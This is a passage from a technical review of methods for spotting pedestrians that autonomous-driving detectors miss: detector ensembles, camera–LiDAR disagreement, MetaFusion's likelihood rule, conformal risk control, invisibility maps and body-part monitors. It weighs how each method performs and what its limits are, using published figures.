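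Most of the tests took place in a driving simulator, with 972 combinations of weather, light and obstruction in a first set and 1,056 in a harsher second set. Fog and low light impaired detection the most. In one clear-weather run at 30 mph (48 km/h), a parked ambulance hid part of the sign. The car needed 25.6 metres to stop comfortably, but the mean score was still close to zero at that distance and passed 0.75 only at about 13.6 metres. The detectors disagreed strongly between those two distances, so a monitor would have warned too late for a comfortable stop.

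Another simulated run in clear weather is more troubling for a monitor based on disagreement, because agreement improved as detection got worse. The researchers had altered the sign's colour, contrast and texture. As the car approached from 35 to 32 metres, the mean score fell from about 0.65 to 0.15, and the standard deviation also fell.

In the real trials, a person drove a test car towards a stop sign with somebody standing partly in front of the sign. On the run at 10 mph (16 km/h), the mean score stayed high from 28 metres to about 12, then dropped from 0.85 to 0.15 at around ten metres before recovering. The drop happened about four metres before the stopping point. The standard deviation rose sharply during the drop, which shows how disagreement can reveal this kind of failure.

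On the run at 25 mph (40 km/h), all five detectors gave the sign a score of almost zero, with a tiny standard deviation, from 39 metres until the car reached its stopping distance of just under 20 metres. Vassilev and colleagues call this a "consensus on non-detection". The mean score passed 0.75 when the car was just over 13 metres away. By their braking formula, a car whose brakes take hold after half a second needs about 14 metres to stop from that speed, so even a quick automatic response would have come slightly too late.

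They describe a low mean with a low standard deviation as a critical indicator of systemic failure. That works in an experiment, where the researchers know a road sign is there. A car on the road gets the same two values from every stretch without a road sign, so it cannot use them as an alarm. Two real runs show that such a consensus can occur, but not how often.

Their calculation may have exaggerated the agreement because it set every score below 0.2 to zero. If one detector had given the sign a score of 0.18 and the others 0.01, the calculation would still have recorded five zeros. A monitor should keep such weak scores, although they will cause more false alarms.

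### How far different networks and sensors help

All five detectors in the NIST study were trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Shared training data is one plausible reason for detectors to miss the same objects, and starting from the same pretrained model is another. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) notes that networks adapted from the same pretrained model tend to settle on similar solutions and lack the variety an ensemble needs. Methods that save computing power by sharing most of a network can have the same weakness. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) tested one such method on small photographs and found that it behaved almost like a single network, with little disagreement between its members even on unfamiliar images.

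Combining detectors with different designs helps more than combining similar ones. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, tested combinations of detectors in a driving simulator. They measured coverage, the average share of objects in an image that at least one detector handles correctly. A single YOLOv8 detector had a coverage of 0.806. Adding the closely related YOLOv5 raised it to 0.845, while adding FCOS, which has a different architecture, raised it to 0.922. Five different designs reached 0.956. Running YOLOv8 on five cameras spaced 30 centimetres apart gave 0.903.

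Coverage overstates how well these combinations find people. It includes phantom detections among the objects, and a phantom from one detector counts as covered if another detector correctly reports nothing there. Adding a detector that produces many phantoms can therefore raise coverage without finding any more people. In the same experiment, all five designs were correct for only 62.8% of objects. They disagreed about roughly a third of the objects, so a monitor would flag too many conflicts for a car to brake for every one.

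Shared misses may also become a larger part of the problem as detectors improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate language models shared more errors, even when their architectures differed. Whether detectors follow this pattern is an open question.

Detectors that use different sensors should make more independent errors than two networks analysing the same image. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* by running a camera detector and a LiDAR detector separately on nuScenes, a large set of street recordings, and noting which of the 187,544 labelled objects each one found. The last column below, calculated from their figures, shows how many objects both detectors would have missed if their misses were independent.

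| Objects | Found by both | Camera only | LiDAR only | Neither | Neither, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians, all distances | 28.4% | 13.7% | 20.8% | 37.1% | 29% |
| All classes, within 10 m | 70.9% | 10.4% | 13.5% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| All classes, beyond 50 m | 19.1% | 3.8% | 18.8% | 58.3% | 48% |

The camera detector missed 57.9% of the pedestrians. The LiDAR detector found 36% of those, so comparing the two detectors would have exposed that share of the camera's misses. Within ten metres, where misses matter most, the LiDAR detector found 72% of the objects the camera detector missed, counting all object classes. Distance explains part of the overlap in misses, since faraway objects are hard for both sensors to detect. But even within ten metres, both detectors missed the same object nearly twice as often as they would have if their misses were independent.

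The high totals include distant and partly hidden pedestrians, and the matching rule is strict for someone seen from above. It requires an IoU of more than 0.3 on the ground plane, so if a person occupies a 70-centimetre square, a box displaced by 40 centimetres counts as a miss. The totals therefore don't mean that a car with these sensors would overlook a third of the people near it. The overlap between the two detectors' misses is more informative, and Cao and colleagues found the same general pattern when they substituted weaker detectors.

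Some failures affect all the sensors, as when a van hides a child, and others arise before the software compares the sensors' data. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) contrasts direct sunlight, which can blind a camera while radar continues to measure distances, with software faults such as a frozen frame. Five detectors that receive the same frozen image may agree even though the road has since changed. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recommends judging a set of sensors by the failure conditions it covers rather than by the number of sensors. For pedestrian detection, this means checking which sensors would still respond to a person in darkness, in glare or behind an obstruction.

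### What repeated analysis costs in time

Yang and colleagues timed their detector's decoder, the part that turns image features into boxes, on a workstation graphics card. A single run took 10.7 milliseconds, and five ensemble members run one after another took 53.4. A car at 50 km/h travels 0.6 metres in the additional 43 milliseconds, which would often be acceptable. The camera's frame rate is a stricter limit, because at 30 frames a second a new image arrives every 33 milliseconds. An ensemble that took 53 milliseconds would have to skip frames or use more hardware, and a self-driving car has to process images from several cameras.

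Running five dropout variants in parallel reduced the time to 18.4 milliseconds. Yang and colleagues' own method, which gives the same decoder five different sets of starting points for its search, took equally long. When combined with dropout, it did better than the ensemble on a joint measure of detection and uncertainty. But all these methods, including the ensemble, shared one encoder, the part that extracts features from the image. If the encoder loses nearly all trace of a person, all five outputs are likely to miss that person.

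Comparing outputs that the car already produces takes less computation. Ramanagopal and colleagues' unoptimised code needed only five milliseconds per frame to calculate the features and classify the candidates. That time excludes the tracker and the stereo calculation, and the stereo comparison also requires running the detector again on the other image. A car that already runs separate camera and LiDAR detectors could look for conflicts between them with little extra computation, and their outputs would be more independent of each other than those from five runs of the same camera network.

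## Searching a segmented image for people the network may have overlooked

Running several detectors takes time, and all of them may give an overlooked person the same low score. A faster approach is to run one network once and examine its low scores. *MetaFusion* (Chan, Rottmann and colleagues, 2019), developed at the University of Wuppertal and Volkswagen, does this for semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes. The network calculates a probability for every class at each pixel, and software normally keeps only the most probable class. A pixel with a probability of 90% for road and 4% for human is labelled road, and the 4% is left out of the output. MetaFusion applies a second rule to the same probabilities, which can label such a pixel as human.

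### Two rules for labelling a pixel

The usual rule, called the Bayes or maximum a posteriori rule, gives each pixel its most probable class. If the probabilities are accurate, no other rule produces fewer wrong pixels. But it counts all errors equally, and where the network is unsure, it tends to favour classes that were common in training. Cityscapes, the collection of German street scenes that Chan and colleagues used, has about 25 times as many road pixels as person pixels.

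The maximum likelihood rule compensates for this imbalance. It divides each probability by the prior, the share of training images in which that pixel belonged to the class, and selects the class with the highest ratio:

usual rule: the class with the largest p(class | image)

likelihood rule: the class with the largest p(class | image) / prior(class)

Suppose the pixel with probabilities of 0.04 for human and 0.90 for road showed a human in 1% of the training images and road in 35%. Dividing each probability by its training frequency gives 0.04/0.01 = 4.0 for human and 0.90/0.35 = 2.6 for road. Unless another class has a higher ratio, the likelihood rule changes the label from road to human. A person at this spot remains unlikely, but is four times as likely as in an average image. With these priors, the rule ranks human above road whenever the probability of human is more than one thirty-fifth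 of the probability of road.

Chan and colleagues calculated a separate prior for every pixel position from 2,975 training images. They also merged the 19 Cityscapes classes into eight categories, including a "human" category for pedestrians and riders. Poles, fences and walls occupy about as few pixels as pedestrians do, so the rule could have favoured a fence over a person if they had kept the original classes.

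The two rules agree on most pixels. An earlier paper from the group, *Application of Decision Rules for Handling Class Imbalance in Semantic Segmentation* (2019), found that they often differ at the edges of objects, where the likelihood rule makes people slightly larger. A thicker outline doesn't reveal another person, so MetaFusion looks only for patches that the likelihood rule labels human and that contain no human pixels under the usual rule, since the network may have overlooked someone there.

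### Sorting possible people from phantoms

Most of these patches are false detections, so MetaFusion filters them with an adapted version of MetaSeg, an earlier method from the same group. For each patch, the filter calculates two measures of the network's uncertainty, the entropy and the margin between the two most probable classes, and averages them over the whole patch, its interior and its edge. It also records the patch's position and the classes of the neighbouring pixels.

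In all, 56 measurements go into a gradient-boosted classifier, a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the previous ones. Chan and colleagues trained it on labelled images to predict whether a patch overlaps a real person by at least one pixel. If the classifier rejects a patch, its pixels return to the labels they had under the usual rule.

The most important measurement by far was the share of bicycle pixels around the patch. A human-shaped patch next to a bicycle is probably a cyclist, but this measurement offers little help in finding someone crossing an open road on foot. The results combine pedestrians and riders, so they may overstate how well the method finds pedestrians. Position was the second most important measurement. The likelihood rule produces many false detections near the borders of the image, where people were so rare in training that dividing by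 the prior amplifies even very weak evidence of a person.

*Detection of False Positive and False Negative Samples in Semantic Segmentation* (Rottmann, Hüger and colleagues, 2019) reports that MetaSeg separated phantom regions from real ones across all classes with an AUROC of 0.88 on the stronger of two networks, compared with 0.78 for average entropy alone. MetaSeg can only assess regions the network has already labelled, so it could not find an overlooked person until the likelihood rule supplied candidates.

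A more recent test suggests that other filters would work about as well. In *From Failure Prediction to Component Selection in Semantic Segmentation*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied a simplified MetaSeg to three networks, using Cityscapes and a set of images taken in fog, rain, snow and darkness. They compared it with a basic model that predicts failure from a region's size, shape, class and probabilities. In each image, they discarded the 10% of regions that a score rated most suspect and counted the phantoms among the rest.

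MetaSeg left fewer phantoms in all twelve comparisons than a ranking by the entropy of the basic model's predictions. Entropy is a weak baseline because it is also low when the model is almost certain that a region is a phantom, so the ranking would keep such regions. Ranking regions by the basic model's predicted chance of failure is the fairer comparison, and MetaSeg had no clear advantage over it. In one case, 24.7% of the remaining regions were phantoms with MetaSeg and 24.5% with the basic model. A developer who already has a trained filter would probably gain little by switching to MetaSeg.

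### What the search found and what stayed hidden

Chan and colleagues tested MetaFusion on 500 Cityscapes images with two versions of the DeepLabV3+ network. One uses MobileNetV2, a compact component for extracting image features, and the other uses the larger and more accurate Xception65. They counted segments, which are connected patches of pixels labelled human. A tight group of people counts as one segment, while a person behind a lamp post can count as two. A real segment counts as found if the network labels even one of its pixels human, and as missed otherwise.

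| Network | Rule | Missed human segments | Phantoms | Extra phantoms per avoided miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | usual | 839 | 865 | – |
| MobileNetV2 | likelihood | 476 | 4,885 | 11.1 |
| MobileNetV2 | MetaFusion | 553 | 1,606 | 2.6 |
| Xception65 | usual | 679 | 774 | – |
| Xception65 | likelihood | 421 | 3,003 | 8.6 |
| Xception65 | MetaFusion | 508 | 1,272 | 2.9 |

With MobileNetV2, the likelihood rule recovered 363 of the 839 missed segments but raised the number of phantoms from fewer than two per image to almost ten. The filter kept 286 of the recovered segments and removed about four fifths of the additional phantoms. It also kept the average IoU over all classes almost unchanged, at 0.680 with MetaFusion compared with 0.684 with the usual rule and 0.600 with the unfiltered likelihood rule.

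If a car treated each patch that passes the filter as a warning, it would receive about two warnings per image, and a little over a quarter of them would mark an overlooked person. That proportion is much higher than with the unfiltered rule, but there would still be far too many warnings for the car to brake at each one. In the example Chan and colleagues show, the additional people are small and barely visible, so many of the recovered segments may show people too far away to affect the car in the next few seconds.

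The more serious limitation is the 476 segments that the likelihood rule misses, which make up 57% of the original misses. The usual rule misses them too, because for a rare class, any patch it finds lies inside one found by the likelihood rule. If the example pixel had a human probability of 0.005 instead of 0.04, its ratio would be 0.5, well below the road's 2.6. The two rules would then agree, leaving no disagreement to investigate, and the filter could not recover the person because it can only remove patches.

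This limitation is clearer with the stronger network, Xception65, which assigns higher probabilities to its chosen classes, so the two rules disagree less often. Xception65 missed fewer people, but the likelihood rule failed to find 62% of those it did miss. The filter also had fewer disputed patches to train on, and it kept only 66% of the recovered segments, compared with 79% for MobileNetV2. Two networks are too few to establish a trend, but a developer should check whether the rules still disagree often enough for this search to work with a more accurate network.

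### Who sets the price of a miss

A developer can also apply the likelihood rule at partial strength. Chan and colleagues replace each prior with (1 − α) + α × prior, where α = 0 gives the usual rule and α = 1 the full likelihood rule. The example pixel is still labelled road at α = 0.99 but is labelled human at α = 0.995.

The last increases in α add more phantoms for each miss they avoid. Without the filter, raising α from 0.995 to 1 recovers nine more segments and adds 1,730 phantoms, or 192 for each avoided miss. With the filter, the best average is at α = 0.99, with 1.7 extra phantoms for each avoided miss and 611 segments still missed. Raising α from there to 1 recovers another 58 segments and adds about six phantoms for each. We can't determine from these data alone where to stop.

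Chan, Rottmann and colleagues (2019), in *The Ethical Dilemma when (not) Setting up Cost-based Decision Rules*, ask who may make that choice. They point out that every rule already gives each kind of error a weight. The usual rule gives the same weight to mistaking a person for road as to mistaking road for a person. The likelihood rule uses a weight of one divided by the prior, which in the example is 100 for overlooking a human and 2.9 for overlooking road. Missing a person therefore counts about 35 times as much as detecting one where there is only road. This ratio results from where people happened to be standing in the training images, not from anyone's judgement that it was right, and it differs from one pixel to the next.

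One network was run with three sets of penalties for its errors, to show how much the penalties matter. The first set penalises every error equally. The "altruistic" set penalises overlooking people most heavily, while the "egoistic" set does the same for overlooking hazards to the car's occupants, such as buildings. The figures below are for pixels in the part of the image where the road usually is. Precision is the share of pixels labelled "person" that do show a person.

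| Costs | Recall of person pixels | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| equal | 95.0% | 89.9% |
| altruistic | 99.8% | 41.1% |
| egoistic | 70.1% | 93.9% |

All three cases used the same network and images. Chan and colleagues chose the costs by hand to represent extreme views, so no carmaker should adopt either set. But the comparison shows that a table of costs, which few people outside a development team would see, can determine whether the network finds 70% or nearly 100% of the person pixels in front of the car.

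They consider several ways to justify the penalty for each type of error and endorse none. One is to follow a principle, such as the German ethics commission's requirement that protecting people takes precedence over other considerations of usefulness. A strict reading would forbid ever mistaking a human for something else. Because a network almost never gives a class a probability of exactly zero, the only safe choice would be to label the whole image as human, and the car could not drive. Another way is to compare the consequences of different penalties, which requires someone to weigh injuries against delays and needless braking. A third is to poll the public, but earlier surveys on similar dilemmas found strong cultural differences.

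The paper recommends transparency about the choice, which is modest and sensible. Uber made such a choice with its one-second braking pause, and the woman in Tempe had no say in it. Pedestrians bear most of the risk when the system misses someone, while the company and its passengers bear much of the inconvenience when it detects someone who isn't there. That is a good reason not to leave the choice to the company alone, and a regulator can review it only if the company has written it down.

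Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, give a box detector an explicit setting, λ, which is the number of phantoms a user will accept to avoid one miss. If a box has a probability p of being real, keeping it adds 1 − p phantoms on average. Discarding it adds p misses on average, equivalent to λp phantoms. The detector should therefore keep the box when p is at least 1/(1 + λ), or about 9.1% when λ = 10.

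Tuning a detector for the best F1 score corresponds to a λ of about 1.8 with their method, so a developer who does this accepts fewer than two phantoms per avoided miss, perhaps without knowing it. But the rule works only if p is accurate, and Taylor and colleagues fitted their probabilities to ordinary American driving images. In fog, 17% of the boxes near the 9.1% limit were real, so the rule would discard boxes that were worth keeping at the chosen λ.

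### A threshold with a limit on expected misses

When a developer chooses how heavily to weigh a missed person against a false detection, that choice determines the number of misses. With conformal risk control, the developer instead sets a limit on misses and accepts however many false detections result. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) describes the general procedure.

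For a pedestrian detector, the developer collects n labelled calibration images that played no part in training. At each candidate threshold τ, they calculate the share of people missed in each image and average these shares to get R(τ). They then choose the highest threshold that satisfies

n/(n + 1) × R(τ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

Here α is the limit and is unrelated to the α in MetaFusion. The term 1/(n + 1) allows for the worst case, in which the detector misses everybody in the next image. For a limit of 10%, the average share missed in calibration can be at most 9.1% with 99 calibration images and 9.9% with 999. For a limit of 1%, 99 images would require a threshold at which the detector misses nobody in any of them, and with fewer images no threshold would qualify.

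The procedure guarantees that the expected share of people missed in the next image is no more than α. This holds for any network, even one with badly calibrated scores. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the procedure on segmenting growths in bowel images. With α set to 10%, the network missed an average of 9.87% of the pixels showing growths over 1,000 random splits of the data.

A limit on the average miss rate allows very uneven results. A detector that finds everyone in nine images and nobody in the tenth meets a limit of 10%. On the road, the failures would probably cluster, because a detector that misses someone in one frame is likely to miss them in the next.

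The original guarantee also requires that loosening the threshold never increases the loss. The share of people missed meets this condition, since a lower threshold only adds boxes. A loss that also counts phantoms does not, because phantoms increase as the threshold falls. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the theory to such losses.

A limit on misses does not limit false detections. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025), which applies the procedure to box detectors, includes an image in which the detector reports the moon as a kite. The guarantee still holds because it covers only the real objects. It also depends on the human labels, and one failure in the paper arose because annotators had labelled a statue as a person.

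### Why fog or a new city breaks the guarantee

The guarantee requires the calibration images and the next image to be exchangeable, meaning that any of them could equally well have been the new one. Driving into fog breaks this condition, possibly for many minutes, because the images then come from a different distribution. A new city can also break it, because its vehicles, clothing, street layouts and light are different.

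Angelopoulos and colleagues calculate that the guaranteed limit rises from α to α plus the sum of the total variation distances between each calibration image's source and the new image's source. This distance is 0 if two sources are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. With 1,000 calibration images, each at a distance of 0.0001, a limit of 10% becomes 20%. At a distance of 0.001, the limit exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. This is a worst case, and the real increase in misses may be small, but there is no way to tell from the calibration data how large it is.

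Taylor and colleagues measured how much the share of missed objects rose in bad weather and darkness, using the detector YOLOv8x and a 20% limit on misses. Their figures cover vehicles as well as people. With a single threshold calibrated on a mixture of fog, rain, snow and sandstorm images, the detector missed 25.1% of the objects in fog. It missed between 28% and 36% at night when the threshold was calibrated on clear days.

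Using a separate threshold for each condition brought the misses back within the limit. This produced between 1.6 and 6.2 phantoms per image in the four kinds of bad weather, and between 43 and 117 at night, which is more than any car could act on. The car must also recognise which condition it is in to use the right threshold, and the researchers' camera-based weather classifiers could not reliably identify fog.

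Their detector also failed to find between 11% and 18% of the objects even at the lowest threshold they allowed, a score of 0.001, so no choice of threshold could guarantee a lower miss rate. Like the 476 segments in Cityscapes, these objects can't be recovered by adjusting the decision rule, which helps only when the network's output contains some usable trace of the person.

Errors can exceed the limit in rare scenes even when the weather and place haven't changed. Combes, Coeurjolly and Dervillé (2026), in *Macro Mondrian Conformal Risk Control*, applied the standard procedure to Cityscapes with a 10% limit on the share of pixels whose true class was missing from the output. The average share was 9.6%. They then grouped the images by how much road was visible, since images with little road tend to contain more vehicles and other objects. The share in the worst group was 18.7%. Lower error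 in calm scenes had offset higher error in crowded ones, where an overlooked person is more likely to matter.

A separate threshold for each group reduced the worst figure to 10.2%. But some groups had so few calibration images that their thresholds had to be extremely cautious, and the areas marked as possibly belonging to a class were on average about 51 times as large as the real ones. Combes and colleagues propose a single threshold that gives more weight to rare, important groups. It kept the worst group at 10.1%, with marked areas about seven times the real size, compared with three times for the standard procedure. This is a reasonable compromise for scenes that a developer has defined as a group, but it offers no protection in conditions missing from the calibration set, such as fog or a foreign city.

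### Later versions of the search

Researchers have since kept MetaFusion's two steps, accepting more candidates and then removing the phantoms, but changed where the candidates come from. *False Negative Reduction in Video Instance Segmentation using Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) applies these steps to video, with a filter that tracks each candidate's measurements over several frames. The extra frames may help some filters more than others. In an earlier test by Rottmann and colleagues, a history of up to ten frames helped a neural network tell phantoms from real regions but helped boosted trees much less.

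Chan, Uhlemeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Learning the Unknown in Semantic Segmentation*, extended the approach to objects that belong to none of the network's classes. They trained the network to spread its probability evenly over all classes for such objects, so that they stand out by their high entropy. A MetaSeg-type filter then removes false candidates. This could reveal lost cargo on the road, but a person whom the network confidently labels as road would still have low entropy.

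Maag and Rottmann (2022), in *False Negative Reduction in Semantic Segmentation under Domain Shift using Depth Estimation*, come closest to dealing with people who leave no trace in the segmentation network's output. They replaced the likelihood rule with a second branch alongside the segmentation network. One network in this branch uses a single camera image to estimate the depth of every pixel. Another uses only that depth map to separate road users from background. If the depth branch gives a pixel a probability above 0.5 of belonging to a road user and the segmentation network has labelled it background, the software changes the label to the class of road user that the segmentation network rates most probable. A pixel can therefore be relabelled as human even if the segmentation network gives that class a probability of only 0.001, provided that every other class of road user scores lower.

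The segmentation and depth-based networks were trained on Cityscapes, and their combination was tested on other German roads, on small obstacles and on street scenes from India, where the ordinary segmentation network had labelled some animals as people, vegetation or fences. The combination overlooked fewer road users than segmentation alone. The area under its precision-recall curve reached 97.1% on Cityscapes and up to 93.8% on the unfamiliar data. A method that found every road user without false detections would score 100%. These are the best results among several combinations of networks and datasets, so they show what the method can achieve under favourable conditions. The depth estimate comes from the same camera image as the segmentation, so glare or darkness that hides a person from one network may hide them from the other.

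## Monitors that mark the place of a likely miss

MetaFusion marks places where a network may have overlooked someone, but only if the network assigned some probability to a person being there. Three monitors published between 2020 and 2023 use other evidence: an infrared camera, a search for body parts, and a record of one detector's past misses. They were built around detectors that are now old, but newer work has taken up the idea of reporting where in the image the analysis is doubtful.

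### A map of what the colour camera cannot show

A thermal infrared camera records heat, so its image changes little after dark. *Pixel Invisibility* (Wang and Wijesekera, 2020) used this stability to train a network that estimates how likely each pixel of a colour image is to hide an object.

They mounted a colour camera and an infrared camera on a car and selected 18,546 pairs of images from daytime drives. The two cameras had slightly different views, so software first aligned each pair. A YOLOv3 detector, already trained on labelled colour images, then processed the colour image, and a second network of the same design learned to reproduce the detector's feature maps from the infrared image. These features are worth copying in daylight because the colour image is clear.

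In poor light, the infrared features stay much the same while the colour features change, so the distance between them at a given place indicates how much the colour image has lost there. Nobody has to label the invisible regions, which would be difficult because an annotator can't mark what a dark photograph doesn't show.

Wang and Wijesekera measured the distance d at three scales and divided each by a cap t:

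invisibility = average of min(d/t, 1) over the three scales

The score is evidently meant to be the mean of three ratios, each a distance divided by its cap, but the formula printed in the paper contains a slip that would give every pixel a score of at least 1. The caps were 4, 3.5 and 3.2, so distances of 2, 1.4 and 0.8 at one pixel give ratios of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25, and a score of 0.38. Finally, the researchers trained another network to predict the map from the colour image alone, so that a car would not need an infrared camera.

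For the test, the researchers labelled 2,000 image pairs from dawn, dusk, night and fog. They compared the marked area with the objects a colour detector had missed, and published results for every condition except fog.

| Time of day | Missed-object pixels inside the marked area | Share of the image marked |
|---|---|---|
| Dawn | 49.2% | 15.4% |
| Dusk | 73.4% | 22.2% |
| Night | 77.5% | 35.9% |

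Marking 35.9% of the pixels at random would cover about 35.9% of the missed-object pixels, so the night map was roughly twice as good as chance. The dawn and dusk maps were about three times as good. But road users cluster around the middle of the picture, so a fixed mask there would also beat chance, and Wang and Wijesekera did not compare their maps with one.

The results also provide little evidence about pedestrians, because only 626 of the 9,928 labelled objects were people, and counting pixels gives one nearby car more weight than several distant pedestrians. The infrared features may also be poor at revealing hidden people, since a detector built from them reached an accuracy of 50.6% for cars at night but only 12.0% for people.

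A high score means that the camera could not have shown an object at that spot, whether or not one was there. An unlit empty field can therefore receive the same score as an unlit pedestrian.

### Heads and limbs without a person

A detector can also miss someone in good light, when parts of the body are easy to recognise but the whole figure is not. In *Preventing Errors in Person Detection*, Schwaiger, Matic and colleagues (2023) built a monitor for this case that compares boxes around whole people with boxes around eight kinds of body part: head, torso, hand, foot, upper and lower arm, and upper and lower leg.

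The monitor reports a likely miss at a body part when no single person box covers enough of it. For example, if a head box covers 400 pixels and the required overlap is half, the monitor gives a warning unless a person box covers at least 200 of those pixels. Human annotators provided the training labels by outlining the body parts in 13,483 photographs.

Schwaiger and colleagues tested three sources of boxes for the comparison: a second person detector, a separate body-part detector, and a single network trained to find both people and parts. The table gives the number of missed people each one found in 11,691 everyday photographs from the COCO collection. The numbers in brackets are "ghost" detections, which matched no labelled person.

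| Detector design | Second person detector | Separate part detector | Single network for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 320 (42) | 2,352 (620) | 2,487 (698) |
| YOLOX | 574 (81) | 1,538 (315) | 1,721 (351) |
| Cascade R-CNN | 138 (19) | 1,768 (689) | 2,477 (833) |

With YOLOX, the part detector found nearly three times as many missed people as a second person detector did, and the gap was much wider with the other two designs. A second network is evidently more useful if it has a different task. The single network needs less computation than two. It also produced fewer phantom people, and with YOLOX the number of images with at least one fell from 799 to 432.

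The monitor based on the single YOLOX network gave a warning for only 45% of the images in which the detector had missed someone. Of its warnings, 84% were correct, partly because the detector failed often, missing someone in 27% of the images. The monitor gave a false alarm for 3.2% of the images without a miss. With a camera running at 30 frames a second, that would be about one false alarm per second, although they would probably come in bursts.

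The test excluded people whose bounding boxes covered fewer than 2,247 pixels, or about 34 by 67. Through a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 1.7-metre adult appears 67 pixels tall at about 25 metres. That distance is little more than the stopping distance from 50 km/h, so the test left out many of the pedestrians for whom an early warning would be most useful.

### Learning from one detector's mistakes

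A developer can train a network on real misses rather than decide in advance what a miss looks like. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2021) took this approach in *Introspective False Negative Prediction for Black-Box Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, after examining the usual explanations for misses. More than 28% of the misses they counted involved objects that were not small, distant, cut off by the edge of the image or largely hidden, so a hand-written list of those causes would not have explained them.

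The training data came from running SSD, a detector trained on everyday photographs, on street images from KITTI. Every labelled car without a matching SSD box became a training example, giving 13,265 missed cars in 5,184 images. A separate network receives only the camera image and predicts the centre, height and width of each car that SSD will miss. During training, it also learns to outline the region containing all the misses, so that the much larger background does not dominate the learning. The method needs no access to the detector's internals, so it could work with a supplier's closed product.

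A predicted box counted as correct if its IoU with a car that SSD had missed was at least 0.5. A box around a car that SSD had found counted as wrong. The network produced 2,078 boxes for the test images, and 1,703 were correct, a precision of 81.95%. SSD had missed 1,933 cars, so the recall was 88.10%.

These figures are impressive, but the task was easier than it sounds because SSD found only 35% of the cars in the test images. A network trained on KITTI to draw boxes around the other 65% is close to being a better car detector. When Yang, Chen and colleagues added its boxes to SSD's output, recall rose to 89%. A developer might have achieved much of this gain by retraining SSD on KITTI.

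Adding the predicted boxes raised SSD's F1 score by 40 percentage points on the KITTI test images, but by only 8.2 points on nuScenes and 4.8 on scenes from a video game. Because every KITTI test image contained at least one missed car, the 375 incorrect boxes don't show how many false alarms the network would raise on a drive where the detector was working well.

Some of those boxes may have been correct. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports that the original labels omitted 41.5% of the objects in a sample of 600 KITTI images. If annotators had left out a car, a box around it would count as wrong. The same problem could affect the ghost body parts, since the original COCO labels omitted 13.1% of objects.

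The published network predicts only missed cars. To use it for pedestrians, a developer would have to collect examples of pedestrians the detector missed and retrain the network on them. A good detector produces few such examples, and they change each time the developer updates the detector.

### Darkness, a parked car and an unfamiliar posture

None of the three papers tests the cases below separately, so the entries are inferences from how each monitor works. The last column applies only if a developer has retrained the miss predictor for people.

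| Pedestrian | Invisibility map | Body-part monitor | Miss predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| In darkness | marks the dark area, with or without a person in it | finds nothing if the body parts are also dark | needs similar night-time misses in its training data |
| Half behind a parked car | marks nothing in good light | can find a head or arm above the car | may find the person if the detector often missed such people in training |
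| In an unfamiliar posture | marks nothing in good light | can find limbs that look normal by themselves | has few examples to learn from |

The body-part monitor is particularly useful when pedestrians are behind parked cars, which hide their legs but leave their heads visible. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), a study of pose and occlusion, found that a detector's miss rate depended much more on whether the ankles and knees were visible than on whether the eyes or nose were.

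In San Francisco, a side camera on a Cruise car captured the feet and lower legs of the woman trapped under it, but the car's software tracked no person there. A body-part monitor is meant to detect this mismatch, although training it on everyday photographs would prepare it poorly for a wide-angle view of someone under a car.

Wang and Wijesekera recommend combining several kinds of failure detector. The invisibility map and the body-part monitor would complement each other well, because the map responds to bad light and the monitor needs good light. However, a system that used both would also produce the false alarms of both.

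### Unknown obstacles in the road

Recent methods for detecting unknown obstacles flag anything on the road that does not look like road, even if it belongs to no class the detector has learned. In principle, this includes a person in a strange posture.

Varghese, Hueger and Maag (2026), in *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation*, mark the places of likely misses without training a new network. They use SAM 2, a general segmentation model that outlines whatever a user points to. Their software marks three points low in the image as road and two higher up as not road, and draws a box around the lower 70% of the frame. SAM 2 then gives every pixel a score for belonging to the road. Low-scoring patches inside the road's outline become candidate obstacles.

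Manhole covers, lane markings and shadows also produce such patches. A second model therefore estimates depth, and the software discards any candidate at the same depth as the road immediately around it. This check raised the F1 score from 23% to 34% on one set of street videos but made little difference on another dataset.

On RoadObstacle, a test set of objects lying on roads, the method reached an area under the precision-recall curve of 51.3%, compared with 30.7% for the best uncertainty method in the comparison. Monte Carlo dropout scored 4.9% and an ensemble 1.1%, which suggests that disagreement between similar networks is a poor indicator of unfamiliar objects. The new method scored only 14.6% on RoadAnomaly, where the objects may be anywhere in the scene, because it searches only the road.

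This restriction is a weakness for pedestrian safety because it excludes somebody on the pavement who is about to step out. Another weakness, which Varghese and colleagues mention, is that a close obstacle can cover one of the points that the software presents to SAM 2 as road. SAM 2 might then include the obstacle in the road, which would be especially dangerous if the obstacle were a pedestrian right in front of the car.

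The test sets consist mainly of things like lost cargo and animals, so the scores don't show how often the method would find a person a detector had missed. *DriveOSS* (2026), a newer benchmark for 3D data, defines an unknown obstacle partly by its location. An object outside the known classes counts if it is on the drivable surface or immediately beside it, but fixed objects farther away, such as benches and bus shelters, don't count.

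### Reliability maps for each region

Other recent systems calculate reliability for every region of the scene, often on a grid seen from above. *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (2026) gives each grid cell a reliability value between 0 and 1, learned partly from how many LiDAR points are missing there. The detector multiplies its features by these values, so areas with damaged data have less influence on its output. This can suppress false detections, but it could also weaken the remaining evidence of a real person. A planner would need to receive these values along with the detections, or the area would look empty.

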